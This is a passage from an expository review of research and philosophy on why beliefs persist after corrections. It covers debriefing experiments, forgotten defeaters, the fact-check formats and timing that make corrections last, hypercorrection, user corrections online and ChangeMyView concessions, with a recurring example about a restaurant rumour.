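Suppose, then, that someone fully accepts that the evidence was worthless. Anderson and colleagues think it is usually a mistake to keep the belief. Applied to a student who read that risk-takers make better firefighters, their argument runs as follows:

1. The two case histories were the only thing that strengthened her belief.
2. She now knows that both were invented.
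3. If everything that strengthened a belief turns out to be worthless, the belief should return to its original state.
4. Her belief should therefore return to its original state.

After the debriefing, it is hard to deny that the student knows the cases were invented, but she may now have other evidence for her belief. Anderson and colleagues concede that even worthless data can lead someone to notice a real causal mechanism, or to remember sound evidence that they had not given enough weight. If the booklet reminded her of a cautious uncle who failed as a firefighter, his failure is still evidence after she learns that the booklet's cases were invented. Her belief may then reasonably stay stronger than it was before she read the booklet.

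They also defend persistence more generally, arguing that a person whose belief has support from several sources should be suspicious of a single challenge to it and not be "buffeted about by every random piece of disconfirming data". If Ruth had also seen an inspector's notice on the restaurant door, learning that the neighbour had made up the story should hardly change her mind.

They answer the case of the uncle by pointing out that the experiment led other students just as easily to the opposite conclusion. Risk-takers can't be both better and worse at the job than students first assumed, so at least one group must have changed its view in the wrong direction.

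That is true, but it does not show that any particular student reasoned badly. Two detectives who find different clues can reasonably suspect different people. The students were in a worse position, because they knew from the debriefing that they had got their booklets at random.

A student who understands this can infer that, with the other booklet, she would probably have thought of equally persuasive reasons for the opposite view. Her reasons still have some value, but she looked for them on only one side, so she should look for reasons on the other side before answering. The students who thought that nobody could find the opposite pattern plausible had evidently not looked for reasons to support it.

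So the argument for returning to the starting point is strong in this experiment only because participants knew how they had come by their reasons, which people seldom know outside a laboratory.

### People who don't keep track of their reasons

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman uses this gap in people's knowledge to defend them for keeping beliefs whose evidence has failed. A person can return a belief to its original state only by knowing which evidence it rests on, and Harman argues that people do not keep such records. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia could not say where they learned it. If they had to drop every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would have very few left.

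Harman therefore proposes a weaker requirement. People should give up a belief if they recognise that it rests on bad reasons, but they don't have to give it up just because they can no longer say what their reasons were.

Harman gives the example of Karen, a student whose aptitude test shows a talent for science and music but little for history. Karen had done well in history, so she decides that the course must have been easy. Later she learns that the scores were someone else's. Under Harman's rule, she has to give up whatever she realises she concluded from the test. But if she no longer connects her belief that the history course was easy with the scores, she may keep it.

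Ruth's dislike of the restaurant could persist in the same way if she concluded from the story about the inspectors that the owner was careless and has since forgotten why she thinks so.

Harman's defence is less convincing for the students in the firefighter experiment. They had read the booklet only minutes earlier, so they had hardly had time to forget where the idea came from. They might still satisfy the rule, because they thought they had good reasons of their own, such as the danger of hanging back at a fire. But they would satisfy it only because they had not noticed how one-sided their search for reasons was, and they would have to reconsider if they did notice.

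The defence fails for someone who knows that a claim is false and keeps reasoning from it. Most of the Michigan students could repeat the retraction, and those who still blamed the paint were justified only if they doubted it or thought they were being asked to list possibilities.

### Forgetting a correction that one accepted

Suppose Ruth believed Colin and gave up the story, but a month later she has forgotten the conversation. The story still sounds familiar, and she believes it again. Philosophers call a correction like Colin's a defeater, because it takes away a person's justification for a belief. The question is whether Ruth regains her justification when she forgets the defeater.

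Under the standard that Anderson and colleagues propose, Ruth should believe the story only as much as she did just after Colin discredited it. The story is no better supported now than it was then, since forgetting his correction is not evidence that inspectors came. But she cannot follow this standard, because she remembers nothing that shows the story is worthless.

Under Harman's rule, she may keep the belief because she doesn't think her reasons are bad. Oddly, this means she gains permission to believe the story by forgetting what was wrong with it. A person who never bothered to remember corrections would have permission to believe a great deal. Harman could answer that the rule is about what people should do with the beliefs they now have, and that they can still be at fault for earlier carelessness.

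Another difficulty is that Ruth has not really kept a belief. Just after talking to Colin, she believed that no inspectors had come, and a rule in favour of keeping one's beliefs would have applied to that belief. She lost it because she forgot, not because she had a reason to give it up, and the same rule now supports keeping the belief that replaced it.

Other philosophers think that whether a belief is justified depends partly on its history. In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), Alvin Goldman describes Sally, who learned from a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy and has since forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. If she had read it in an unreliable tabloid and forgotten that, her belief would be unjustified, even though it would feel the same to her. Ruth's case is worse than the tabloid version, because she once knew that her source was no good.

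Michael Huemer reaches a similar result in *The Problem of Memory Knowledge* (1999). On his view, a remembered belief is justified only if the person had good grounds for adopting it and was justified in retaining it from then on. Ruth may have had good grounds when she first heard the story, but she gave up the belief when Colin corrected her, and she had no new grounds when she took it up again.

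Jennifer Lackey takes a more lenient view in *Memory as a Generative Epistemic Source* (2005), arguing that a remembered belief can become justified when a defeater goes away. If forgetting the defeater were enough, Ruth's belief would be justified again. That seems too generous when the defeater was true and she simply forgot it. Saying her belief was justified again would be more plausible if Colin had later admitted that he made up the burst pipe.

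The views conflict less if we judge the belief separately from the person who holds it. Ruth's belief is badly supported, and anyone who remembers the conversation with Colin can see that. But she is not unreasonable in the same way as someone who remembers the correction, accepts it and ignores it. If she dropped the story as soon as Colin reminded her, she would have done everything Harman asks of her.

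She can also take into account that her memory is unreliable. Suppose she remembers 100 stories about local businesses, ten of which have been corrected, and she has forgotten half of those corrections. She then remembers no correction for 95 of the stories, and she once knew only five of those to be false. If corrections are this rare and most uncorrected stories are true, she can reasonably rely on a story that she doesn't remember anyone correcting.

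If 60 of the 100 stories have been corrected, she will have forgotten 30 of the corrections, and 30 of the 70 stories that seem uncorrected will be false. She should be much less sure of any of those 70. She should also be less sure about subjects on which false claims and corrections are both common, such as vaccines or election candidates. A feeling that someone confirmed a story is not much better evidence that it is true, since people in the one-month study often remembered a correction as a confirmation.

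Ruth would therefore be wise to treat the restaurant story as uncertain and to check it before acting on it or repeating it. When her friends suggested eating there, she asked if it was the place the inspectors had closed. It was reasonable to ask, and anyone who knew about the burst pipe could have answered her.

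## What makes a correction last

Colin could correct Ruth by simply saying that no inspectors came, by telling her about the burst pipe, or by bringing the subject up again next week. Researchers have compared many such options, but they have usually tested people within minutes of the correction.

A better correction could leave Ruth less convinced of the story a month later, either by lowering her belief further at first or by slowing its return. A test given right after the correction can detect only the first advantage, and can't show whether it will last.

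### A new explanation, and reasons to accept it

A replacement explanation tells people what really caused an event. In the warehouse experiments, evidence of arson largely stopped students from blaming the paint. According to the mental-model account, the new cause fills the gap that a retraction leaves. This cause may also be easier to recall than a denial, because someone who wonders why the restaurant closed can think of a burst pipe without remembering the conversation with Colin. If so, a replacement should be especially useful after a delay.

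One experiment in *You don’t have to tell a story!* tested corrections of this kind after two days. Its 770 participants each read four news reports. In one report, an article blamed a wildfire on arson, and a second article explained that a rotten power pole had fallen and brought down a power line. The corrections greatly reduced reliance on the false cause, both immediately and two days later, although the effect was smaller after the delay.

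After two days, answers that fitted the false cause had become more common, both for reports that had mentioned and retracted it and for reports that had never mentioned it. The persistence effect was about as small as at first, so the false cause had not necessarily regained its influence. People who forget the details of a wildfire have to guess, and arson is a reasonable guess.

Every correction in this experiment supplied a new cause, so the experiment can't show whether these corrections lasted better than a bare retraction would have. The arson experiment did make that comparison, but only within a single session. *Vaccination against misinformation* notes that replacement causes have sometimes had no effect, and that a credible one is often impossible to find outside the laboratory. If nobody knew why the restaurant had closed, for example, Colin could only deny the story.

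He could still give reasons for his denial, for instance that the council publishes its inspections and lists none for that month. Delayed tests provide better support for giving reasons. In Rich, Van Loon and colleagues' experiment on common misconceptions, students who had read short explanations still did much better a week later. The explanations may have worked by convincing students at the start rather than by slowing forgetting.

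More detail may help too, but the evidence is weak. Swire and colleagues found that detailed corrections worked better than brief ones after one to three weeks, but only in people under 65, and the difference was barely significant.

### Showing the false and true versions together

A fact-check can show the false claim marked as false, the true version marked as true, or both. Wahlheim and colleagues compared these three formats in two online experiments in the United States. The final test came after a week in one experiment (351 people) and after a month in the other (369 people).

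The researchers took 48 topics from fact-checking websites and wrote a true and a false headline for each. For example, one false headline named Virginia as the state that receives the most federal money, when it is California. Participants read 24 false and 24 true headlines without labels and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. They then saw corrections of 18 of the false headlines, six in each format, and confirmations of 18 of the true ones. The other headlines received neither.

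Participants rated the accuracy of the original headlines immediately afterwards and again a week or a month later. They also rated how certain they were that the researchers had corrected each one. The table compares the three formats.

| What the correction showed | Belief just after | Belief after a week | Belief after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| False version only | Joint lowest | In between | Joint highest |
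| True version only | Highest | Highest | Joint highest |
| False version, then true version | Joint lowest | Lowest | Lowest |

Belief rose again after every kind of correction, but after a month it was still lower than belief in uncorrected false headlines. Showing both versions had a modest advantage over the next best format, about a fifth of the typical spread in ratings (*d* = 0.21) at both delays.

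At first, marking the false version as false worked as well as showing both versions, but it lost more of its effect over a month than over a week. Someone who remembers only that the Virginia headline was wrong has nothing to put in its place. Showing only the true version was the least effective format both immediately and after a week, further evidence against the old advice to leave out the myth.

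People were best at recognising later that a headline had been corrected when the correction had shown both the true and false versions, and worst when it had shown only the false one. Wahlheim and colleagues counted a correction as recognised only if the participant was certain of it.

When people recognised a correction both at the first test and a month later, their belief stayed far below its original level (*d* above 1). When they recognised it only at the first test, belief returned to about where it had started. When they recognised it at neither, the correction had little or no lasting benefit, and in some conditions belief ended up higher than before.

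Wahlheim and colleagues describe those increases as familiarity backfire, but they grouped the headlines by what participants remembered, which the experimenters did not assign. People who find a headline convincing may assume that nobody corrected it. Some participants may also have mistaken a correction for a confirmation, because a true version marked as true looked much like a confirmation. Someone who vaguely remembers a "true" label on something about federal money could later apply it to the Virginia headline. This would explain why, for corrections that showed only the true version, the increase appeared both immediately and after the delay. Average belief did not rise above its starting point with any correction format.

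### Two theories of co-activation

Co-activation would explain why it helps to show both versions. When people read that Virginia is wrong and then that California is right, they have both states in mind together and can store them as a contrast. Two theories start from this idea but differ on what happens next.

Kendeou and colleagues developed the Knowledge Revision Components framework to explain how people learn from refutations. According to the framework, new information becomes part of the same network in memory as the old. As people add more correct information to the network, that information becomes more active and the false claim less so. Wahlheim and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit their results well, because belief in the false headlines rose over time.

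According to the Memory-for-Change framework, developed by Jacoby, Wahlheim and others, people store the old claim, the new one and the fact that one replaced the other. They benefit from this record only if they can recollect it. Bringing the old claim back to mind also makes it easier to retrieve, so if recollection fails, the claim competes more strongly with the truth.

This theory predicts, unusually, that strengthening a false claim before correcting it helps people who remember the correction and harms those who forget it. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues, 2024) tested this with younger and older adults. Participants saw false headlines once or three times, then read a series of true headlines and tried to spot which ones contradicted those. One to three days later, they tried to recognise or recall the true details.

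Seeing a false headline three times made people more likely to notice its correction, remember the correction later and give the true detail. It also made them more likely to give the false detail by mistake. People made this mistake more often when they had noticed the correction but no longer remembered it, as the theory predicts. Older adults noticed corrections as often as younger ones but remembered fewer of them.

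If Ruth had heard about the inspectors from three different neighbours, she would probably have noticed more easily that Colin was contradicting the story. But she would also have been more likely to rely on the story again once she forgot what he said.

The advantage of showing both versions could be explained without either theory, because those corrections were on screen for longer. Participants saw each version for eight seconds, so they spent 16 seconds on corrections that showed both, which could have made them easier to remember. Wahlheim and colleagues did not show single versions for 16 seconds because people in pilot tests got bored. They cite earlier experiments in which showing the false version first improved memory for the true one, even though the extra time went to the false one.

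That is a fair reply, but those experiments mainly concern memory for the true detail rather than belief in the false headline. The corrections that gave both versions also contained more information. An experiment with equal viewing times would show how much of the benefit comes from the contrast itself. This hardly matters for Colin, because mentioning both the inspectors and the pipe always takes a little longer than mentioning one.

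### Repeating a correction

Repeating a correction should make it easier to remember, but may add little if people already remember it. *Vaccination against misinformation* summarises earlier research in which repeating a retraction helped only when people had also read the false claim several times.

In *Will Spacing Retractions Modulate the Continued Influence Effect?*, Arreola found that two retractions of a claim in a news story were no better than one. In a second experiment, three retractions reduced references to the claim more than one did. Putting other news messages between the retractions made no difference.

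The null result for spacing comes from an interval of only a few news messages, so it is weak evidence about a correction repeated after a week. Spacing is probably more useful once people have begun to forget. The panel experiments on fact-checks used longer intervals, and their results were mixed for repeated corrections and more encouraging for accuracy reminders.

### When to correct

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) tested whether it is best to label a false headline before people read it. In two experiments, 2,683 people read true and false headlines from social media. A "true" or "false" tag appeared before, during or after each headline, and a control group saw no tags. The final test came a week later.

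Tags worked best when they appeared after people had read the headline. Brashier and colleagues found that these tags reduced the number of headlines people misjudged a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown during reading. Estimates for tags shown beforehand ranged from a 6.6% increase in errors to a 5.7% reduction. Perhaps people who see the tag first have no need to judge the headline for themselves, whereas those who see it afterwards learn whether their own guess was right.

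These results don't mean that a fact-checker should wait. All the tags appeared within moments of the headline, and a correction that comes days later may miss many of the people who saw the claim. The delay also gives people time to repeat the claim.

Studies disagree about whether a longer wait before a correction makes it less effective. Rich and Zaragoza (2020), in *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, compared corrections made ten minutes and two days after a false claim and found no significant difference. Jia (2024), in *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, reports that another team found the same in 2022, and then extended the wait to a week.

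In Jia's study, 86 students read short stories containing a false claim and then read a correction immediately, a day later or a week later. When the correction gave an alternative explanation, students relied on the claim more after a week's wait than after a day's wait or none. When the correction came from an authoritative source, they relied on the claim more after a week's wait than after a day's, but not significantly more than after no wait. Direct ratings of belief mostly showed no effect of timing.

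The groups had only 25 to 31 students each. Jia also had no control groups, so it is unclear whether the correction became less effective or students answered differently just because they had forgotten the beginning of the story. Students answered the final questions straight after the correction, so the study can't show whether a prompt correction lasts longer than a late one.

### Errors that people are sure of

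If a late tag works by correcting a guess, people might learn most from it when they were sure they were right. Experiments with general-knowledge questions have repeatedly found that people are more likely to correct a wrong answer after feedback if they were confident in it, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect.

Surprise is one likely reason a correction lasts. Fazio (2010), in *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*, found that people remembered the source of feedback better after confident errors and after correct answers they had been unsure about. Both outcomes are unexpected, so people probably pay more attention to them. Knowledge of the subject may also matter. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* reports the hypercorrection effect in a college horticulture course, where students who already knew more tended to be more confident and also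 corrected their errors more effectively.

Whether confident errors stay corrected is less clear. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, asked students science questions, such as what a camel stores in its hump. The students rated their confidence in each answer and then saw the correct one. Half of them answered the questions again almost immediately, and the rest did so a week later. Memory Key's *The problem in correcting false knowledge* gives the results for the 50 students.

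| What students did with their original errors | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected them, lowest confidence | 79% | 43% |
| Corrected them, highest confidence | 92% | 64% |
| Repeated them, lowest confidence | 3–4% | 14% |
| Repeated them, highest confidence | 3–4% | 23% |

Confident errors were more likely than others to return, but they were also more likely to stay corrected. Both can be true because students who forget the right answer don't always go back to their old one, and a student who had only been guessing has no firm answer to go back to. If the percentages in the table are shares of all the original errors, students who didn't give the right answer after a week repeated their original error about 64% of the time when they had been most confident (23 of every 36) and 25% of the time when they had been least confident (14 of every 57).

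The results in Fazio's dissertation are more encouraging. Confident errors that students corrected after feedback were still corrected a week later. A student who has given the right answer once has already practised recalling it, which might explain the difference. Duke Today (2012) reports that the researchers who ran the 2011 experiment recommend more of this practice, because repeatedly recalling information helps people retain it. Their experiment had no practice group, so it doesn't show how well practice would prevent old errors from returning. The fact-checks with a graph and a multiple-choice question, which still helped people after four weeks, come a little closer to testing this.

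Surprise may also make people more receptive to false corrections. In *Memory and truth*, some participants gave the right answer and then received a wrong one to learn. The correlation between confidence in the original answer and learning the new one was 0.29 for true feedback and 0.11 for false feedback. The correlation for false feedback was not significantly above zero, but it also did not differ significantly from the one for true feedback, so the experiment does not establish whether hypercorrection favours true corrections over false ones.

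These experiments used facts that few people have strong feelings about. Being sure what a camel keeps in its hump is different from being committed to a view about vaccines, and a person with such a commitment may question a correction that surprises them.

### Warnings and inoculation

Warnings should make people check a claim more carefully when they encounter it, or search their memory for a correction before using it. They reduce the continued influence of misinformation but don't eliminate it. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that in earlier research, a warning combined with a replacement explanation worked better than either alone.

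Inoculation adds practice to the warning by showing people a weak or harmless example of misinformation and then refuting it. In the *Vaccination against misinformation* experiment, half of the 137 participants, mostly students, read that a food ingredient might be dangerous and then that several research teams had found it safe. They rated whether the ingredient should be banned, and learned from the rating how much the false claim had influenced them. They also read about how misinformation works, much as in a process debriefing.

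All the participants then read six short news stories and answered open questions about them. Inoculation clearly reduced reliance on a retracted claim when the retraction came from someone both well informed and trustworthy, such as the director of an anti-doping committee. In that case, people used the claim about as little as if they had never read it. The benefit was small when the source was trustworthy but poorly informed, and not significant when the source was well informed but had a reason to lie, such as a footballer's manager.

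Inoculated people were also less likely to give answers that fitted the claim when the story had never mentioned it, so they may have become more cautious about suggesting any cause, not just better at using retractions. Everyone answered the questions in the same session, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. Inoculation against persuasion can last for weeks or months, but people may not remember to apply it to a claim that is later retracted.

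When only one correction is possible, it may be better to give it after the claim. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes an experiment in which a rebuttal of a false claim about fair trade worked better after the claim than before it. This agrees with the results for tags on headlines.

### Explaining the mistake or telling a story

Explaining how a false claim arose should remove the suspicion that someone had a good reason for making it. Colin might tell Ruth that the neighbour had confused two restaurants, or had invented the story out of spite. Connor Desai and Reimers tested both kinds of explanation by showing 365 people the warehouse fire story as a series of tweets. The correction either only denied that there had been paint and gas, or also explained that the claim was a mistake or a lie.

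All three corrections worked about equally well. People who read no correction referred to the paint and gas 2.9 times as often as those who read the plain denial, 3.3 times as often as those who read about a mistake, and 2.8 times as often as those who read about a lie. A second experiment with 158 people also found no clear difference.

This is only weak evidence of no difference, because the first experiment is compatible with the mistake explanation producing anywhere from 44% fewer to 32% more references than the plain denial. Both experiments also tested people immediately, and an explanation with no immediate benefit could still make the correction easier to remember later.

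The choice of story mattered much more than the wording of the correction. The second experiment also used a story about a van crash that an early report blamed on a drunk driver. Among people who read a correction of that claim, 18% to 25% acknowledged the correction but still used the claim, compared with 50% to 81% for the warehouse fire. Connor Desai and Reimers can't explain the difference, since they had designed the two stories to have the same structure.

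The null result for storytelling is stronger. Communicators often recommend stories because stories hold attention, are easy to remember, and may meet with less argument. *You don't have to tell a story!* is a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect their data. Its three experiments, with 2,279 people in total, compared plain corrections with stories that contained much the same information. For the myth that stress causes stomach ulcers, the plain correction explained the evidence that a bacterium is the main cause, while the story described a scientist who drank a broth containing the bacteria to prove it.

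Corrections written as stories worked no better than plain ones, either immediately or after two days. For most comparisons, the data were roughly 4 to 18 times more likely if the format made no difference than if it did. The third experiment tested whether stories helped with unwelcome corrections, by recruiting only conservatives and correcting two claims likely to appeal to them. The stories didn't help, and on one measure the plain versions did slightly better after two days. People in a pilot test had rated the plain versions a little more informative, which may explain the difference.

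The experiments suggest that presenting a correction as a story doesn't help people remember it, at least over two days. But participants had to read every correction, so the experiments couldn't test whether stories attract readers who would otherwise scroll past.

### Which methods have delayed evidence

The table ranks the methods by how strong the evidence is that they help after a delay. Showing both versions comes first because it is the only format that outperformed other corrections after a month, and because the result appeared in two experiments. The tags come next. They were tested on more participants, with the same amount of information in each condition, but after a shorter delay. Replacement explanations would rank much higher if the table used only tests given right after the correction.

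| Method | Longest delay | Result after the delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the false and true versions together | 1 month | Lower belief than with either version alone | Longer viewing time |
| Label a headline after people read it | 1 week | Fewer errors than with earlier labels | Tested only moments after reading |
| Give reasons | 1 week; up to 3 weeks for added detail | More errors corrected than without reasons | Small samples |
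| Repeat the correction | Several weeks | Longer-lasting in one study, only restored in another | Mixed results |
| Give a replacement explanation | 2 days | Still effective | No bare retraction for comparison |
| Tell the correction as a story | 2 days | No benefit | Everyone had to read it |
| Inoculate people beforehand | **Tested only at once** | Unknown | May cause general caution |
| Explain where the error came from | **Tested only at once** | Unknown; no benefit at first | Imprecise estimates |
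| Correct within a day, not after a week | **Tested only at once** | Unknown; mixed results at first | Small groups, no controls |
| Space out repeated corrections | **No delayed evidence** | Unknown; no benefit within one story | Very short intervals |

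## Corrections in online arguments between people

Ruth conceded to Colin in a private conversation. Suppose instead that she posts the story about the inspectors in an online neighbourhood group, and Colin replies underneath about the burst pipe. After some argument, she writes, "Fair enough, I was wrong." Forty neighbours read the exchange, and her original post stays up.

Her concession shows what she is willing to say in public, but not what she believes as she types it or what she will believe in three months. She might concede because she is tired of arguing, or be convinced and refuse to say so in front of the neighbours. She might also mean it and later believe the story again, as participants in the one-month memory study did with some of the myths they had rejected.

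### Sincere agreement can be brief

Psychologists distinguish public compliance, which means going along with others to fit in, from private acceptance, which is a real change of opinion. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, tried to tell the two apart by retesting people later. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces and after each one saw what was supposedly the average rating from 200 other students. They rated the faces again after one, three or seven days, or three months.

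The group's opinion influenced the students' ratings for no more than three days. Huang and colleagues conclude that the students had privately changed their minds for a short time, since mere compliance would not have lasted for days. The study had only 22 participants, according to *An opinion due to social conformity lasts only a few days* (2014), and nobody gave them a reason to change their ratings. Colin did give Ruth a reason, so her agreement might last longer. Still, the result suggests that someone can sincerely agree and then sincerely disagree within a week.

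An online argument also leaves a record. *Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes between a person's private change of mind, what they now say, and an amendment to their original post. In Liu's computer simulation, groups of 36 simulated people see part of the evidence about an alleged wrong, and many publicly condemn the accused. They then see the full context, which changes some of their private judgements. In each of 24 rounds they say something new, and they have a 50% chance of also revisiting their old accusation. What they say depends partly on what their neighbours seem to think.

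Among the simulated people who had privately changed their judgement, 30% never amended their accusation when they judged their neighbours' opinions by the latest comments, compared with 49% when they judged by the old posts. With no social influence, everyone amended the accusation at some point, but 15% were condemning the accused again in the final round because the model makes people's statements partly random.

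These percentages depend on Liu's assumptions and don't estimate what real people do. But the simulation suggests that outdated posts may survive because each one makes the old view look more popular, which makes other people less willing to amend theirs. The difference between the two versions disappeared when everyone revisited their old post in every round.

### What onlookers take from a correction

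Most experiments on corrections by ordinary users test onlookers, because participants judge someone else's post. For *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,000 people each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In March 2021, participants saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw the posts without comments. A second saw a short user comment debunking each of four false posts, and a third saw the same kind of comment with a link to a news organisation's fact-check.

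Participants rated how accurate each claim was and how likely they were to share the post on scales from 0 to 3. The table shows how much the comments changed the average ratings of the corrected posts.

| Country | Accuracy, comment only | Accuracy, comment and link | Sharing, comment only | Sharing, comment and link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
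| India | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |

The only statistically significant effects were the two that comments with links had in India. Across the three countries, adding a link lowered accuracy ratings by a further 0.05 points, which was not significant. The links were hard to miss, since Facebook's preview showed the fact-check's title and source.

British participants had little false belief to correct. Judging from the percentage changes that Altay and colleagues report, the group without comments rated the false claims about 0.85 on average in the UK, compared with about 1.5 in Brazil and India. The comments were also very short, and participants couldn't click on the links, so a fuller explanation might have worked better. Even the larger effects of the COVID-19 fact-checks described earlier were undetectable within two months. Altay and colleagues tested people only once, so it is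 unknown how long the smaller effects of user comments last.

In *The Power of the Crowd*, Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025) report experiments in Germany, Italy and the UK that used 47 posts on subjects from climate change to 5G. Comments that called a false story false made people think it less accurate. More worryingly, comments that called a true story false had the same effect, even when the story carried a news outlet's logo. They also cite earlier research in which people became less likely to believe the true claim that tick bites can cause an allergy to red meat after other users said it was wrong.

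Stöckel and colleagues think readers treat a critical comment as a warning and don't examine its argument closely. That would help explain why adding a link made so little difference in the three-country study. It would also mean the effect might not last, because a reader who has only noticed a warning has no explanation to remember.

Crowd-written notes are a more organised form of user correction. On X (formerly Twitter), users can write a Community Note on a misleading post, and other users help decide which notes everyone sees. Altay and colleagues expect such notes to do more than ordinary comments because they can be longer and more prominent. The researchers also cite evidence that notes reduce the spread of misinformation if the crowd is politically balanced. Liu describes 2026 research by Chuai and colleagues that found notes affected how far posts spread and whether their authors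 deleted them.

Spread and deletion matter, but they don't measure belief. A person may delete a post because the note convinced them, or just to stop the embarrassment. Deleting it also makes the exchange harder to find later, when the person may have forgotten why the claim was wrong.

### How people respond to being corrected

He, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective or Backfire*, studied what happened after Twitter users replied to false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, such as that the vaccines change people's genes. They found about 255,000 corrective replies, of which 34,765 received a reply. Roughly six in seven corrections therefore got no response, which could mean that people agreed with them, held them in contempt or never read them.

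The corrections that got a response received 55,549 replies in total. About 43% supported the false claim, 37% supported the correction and 20% did neither. Anyone could reply, so the 43% is not the share of corrected people who refused to change their minds. The language model GPT-4 sorted the replies, and its labels matched human judgements well but not perfectly.

He and colleagues say a correction had a "backfire effect" if some replies supported the false claim and none opposed it. Backfire usually means that a correction strengthens someone's belief in the false claim. These replies don't show that, because someone who insists that the vaccine contains microchips may have been just as sure before reading the correction.

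Corrections that attracted only agreement were slightly more polite than those that attracted only disagreement, linked to a credible source more often, and refuted the claim less forcefully. Politeness may have encouraged agreement, but people may also be more polite to someone who seems reasonable, and a reasonable person is more likely to agree. The study didn't randomize tone, so it can't separate these explanations.

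*Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment on Twitter users who had posted false political news and whom another user then corrected. According to MIT News, after the correction they retweeted news that was lower in quality and more partisan, and their retweets contained more toxic language.

This isn't evidence that they believed the corrected story more strongly. A person can accept that a story was false, resent being corrected in front of their followers, and be hostile to the other side for the rest of the day. But the result suggests that public correction can have a harmful effect that ordinary survey experiments can't detect, because their participants read fact-checks alone, with nobody to be embarrassed in front of.

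### Changed views on Reddit

The best public record of concessions comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded by a comment replies with the Greek letter delta and explains how and why their view changed (Tan et al., 2016, *Winning Arguments*).

Few comments earn a delta, but a large share of posts lead to at least one. Of the 3,690,687 comments in *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022), 38,165 earned a delta, or about 1%. Even among comments that the poster answered, only about 7% did. But a post can attract many comments, and it takes only one to change the poster's view. In *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues (2022) collected data on social and political topics, in which about 47% of posts led to at least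 one delta.

People can award a delta without abandoning their opinion. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals from cases in which posters modify their view or only acknowledge a good point. For example, a WLRN radio report (2017) describes Liz Weeks, who judged gifts by how useful they were to the recipient. After 35 pages of objections to this standard had failed to move her, someone accepted her premise and pointed out that cash isn't always the most useful gift, because people don't always know the best thing to buy themselves. She called it "a very good point" and awarded a delta, though she could still judge gifts by their usefulness.

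The forum's users are also unusual in that they volunteer to have their views challenged, and the rules encourage them to be proud of changing their minds. Ruth's neighbours would not give her credit for changing her mind. Concessions on ChangeMyView may therefore be more sincere than those elsewhere, or just easier to make.

Petruzzellis and colleagues came closest to following people up. They compared about 14,000 users who had awarded a delta with about 15,000 who had posted but not awarded one, and tracked which of 51 social and political forums each user commented in during the year before and the year after. Overall, users who had awarded a delta were no more likely to leave or join forums than the others.

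There were seven exceptions, mostly satirical or highly partisan forums. For example, users who had awarded a delta were about 20% more likely to leave a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, though Reddit restricted and eventually banned that forum. For most of the seven, these users were more likely both to join and to leave, so the pattern doesn't show opinions moving in one direction. It is also weak evidence of whether people kept their new views, since someone can change their mind about gun control, or change it back, without joining or leaving any forum.

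No published study appears to have checked months later whether people who conceded an online argument still held their new view. The experiments on belief regression suggest that some would return to their old one. But ChangeMyView posters have usually argued at length and then written down what persuaded them, which may make the correction easier to remember than one they read in a survey.

To find out whether concessions in online arguments are sincere and whether they last, researchers could ask posters privately for their opinion before the argument, just after it and again some months later. The second answer would reveal insincere concessions, and the third would reveal those that faded. They would also need a comparison group whose posts had not yet received replies, because opinions drift even when nobody challenges them.

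### Misremembering what one used to believe

Researchers can't rely on asking people, months later, whether an argument changed their minds. In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, high school students gave their opinion on transporting pupils by bus to achieve racial integration. They then discussed it in small groups whose members all agreed, except for one person secretly working for the experimenters, who argued strongly for the other side. The students' opinions moved towards that person's position. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new ones.

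Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found the same kind of error in beliefs about a factual question, whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. At the start of a semester, students rated their belief on a nine-point scale, and only those with fairly strong views took part. Six to eleven weeks later, they read a long text that presented the research as supporting one side, then rated their belief again and tried to circle the number they had first given.

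The table shows average scores from two experiments, with 128 and 117 students. Scores run from 1 (the strongest version of a student's original view) to 9 (the strongest version of the opposite view).

| What students read | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text against their view, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Text for their view, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
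| Text against their view, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Text for their view, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read a text against their view changed that view by 1.79 points on average. But based on their recollections, the change was only 0.44 points (4.02 minus 3.58), so they noticed about a quarter of it. The second experiment gave almost the same result.

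Some of this error would have occurred without persuasion. Wolfe and Williams had picked students with strong views, and people picked for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time. Students who read a text supporting their view also remembered their original belief as milder than it was, by 0.42 points in both experiments. With these students' changes subtracted, the opposing texts still moved belief by about 1.4 points and the memory of the original belief by about 0.9, roughly two thirds as far.

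Wolfe and Williams offer two explanations for why people misremember their earlier beliefs, and both could be right. People may recall their current belief instead of the old one because it comes to mind easily. They may also assume that their opinions are stable, and so infer their old belief from their current one. Students who remembered the text better were no better at recalling their original belief, so careful reading doesn't seem to prevent the error.

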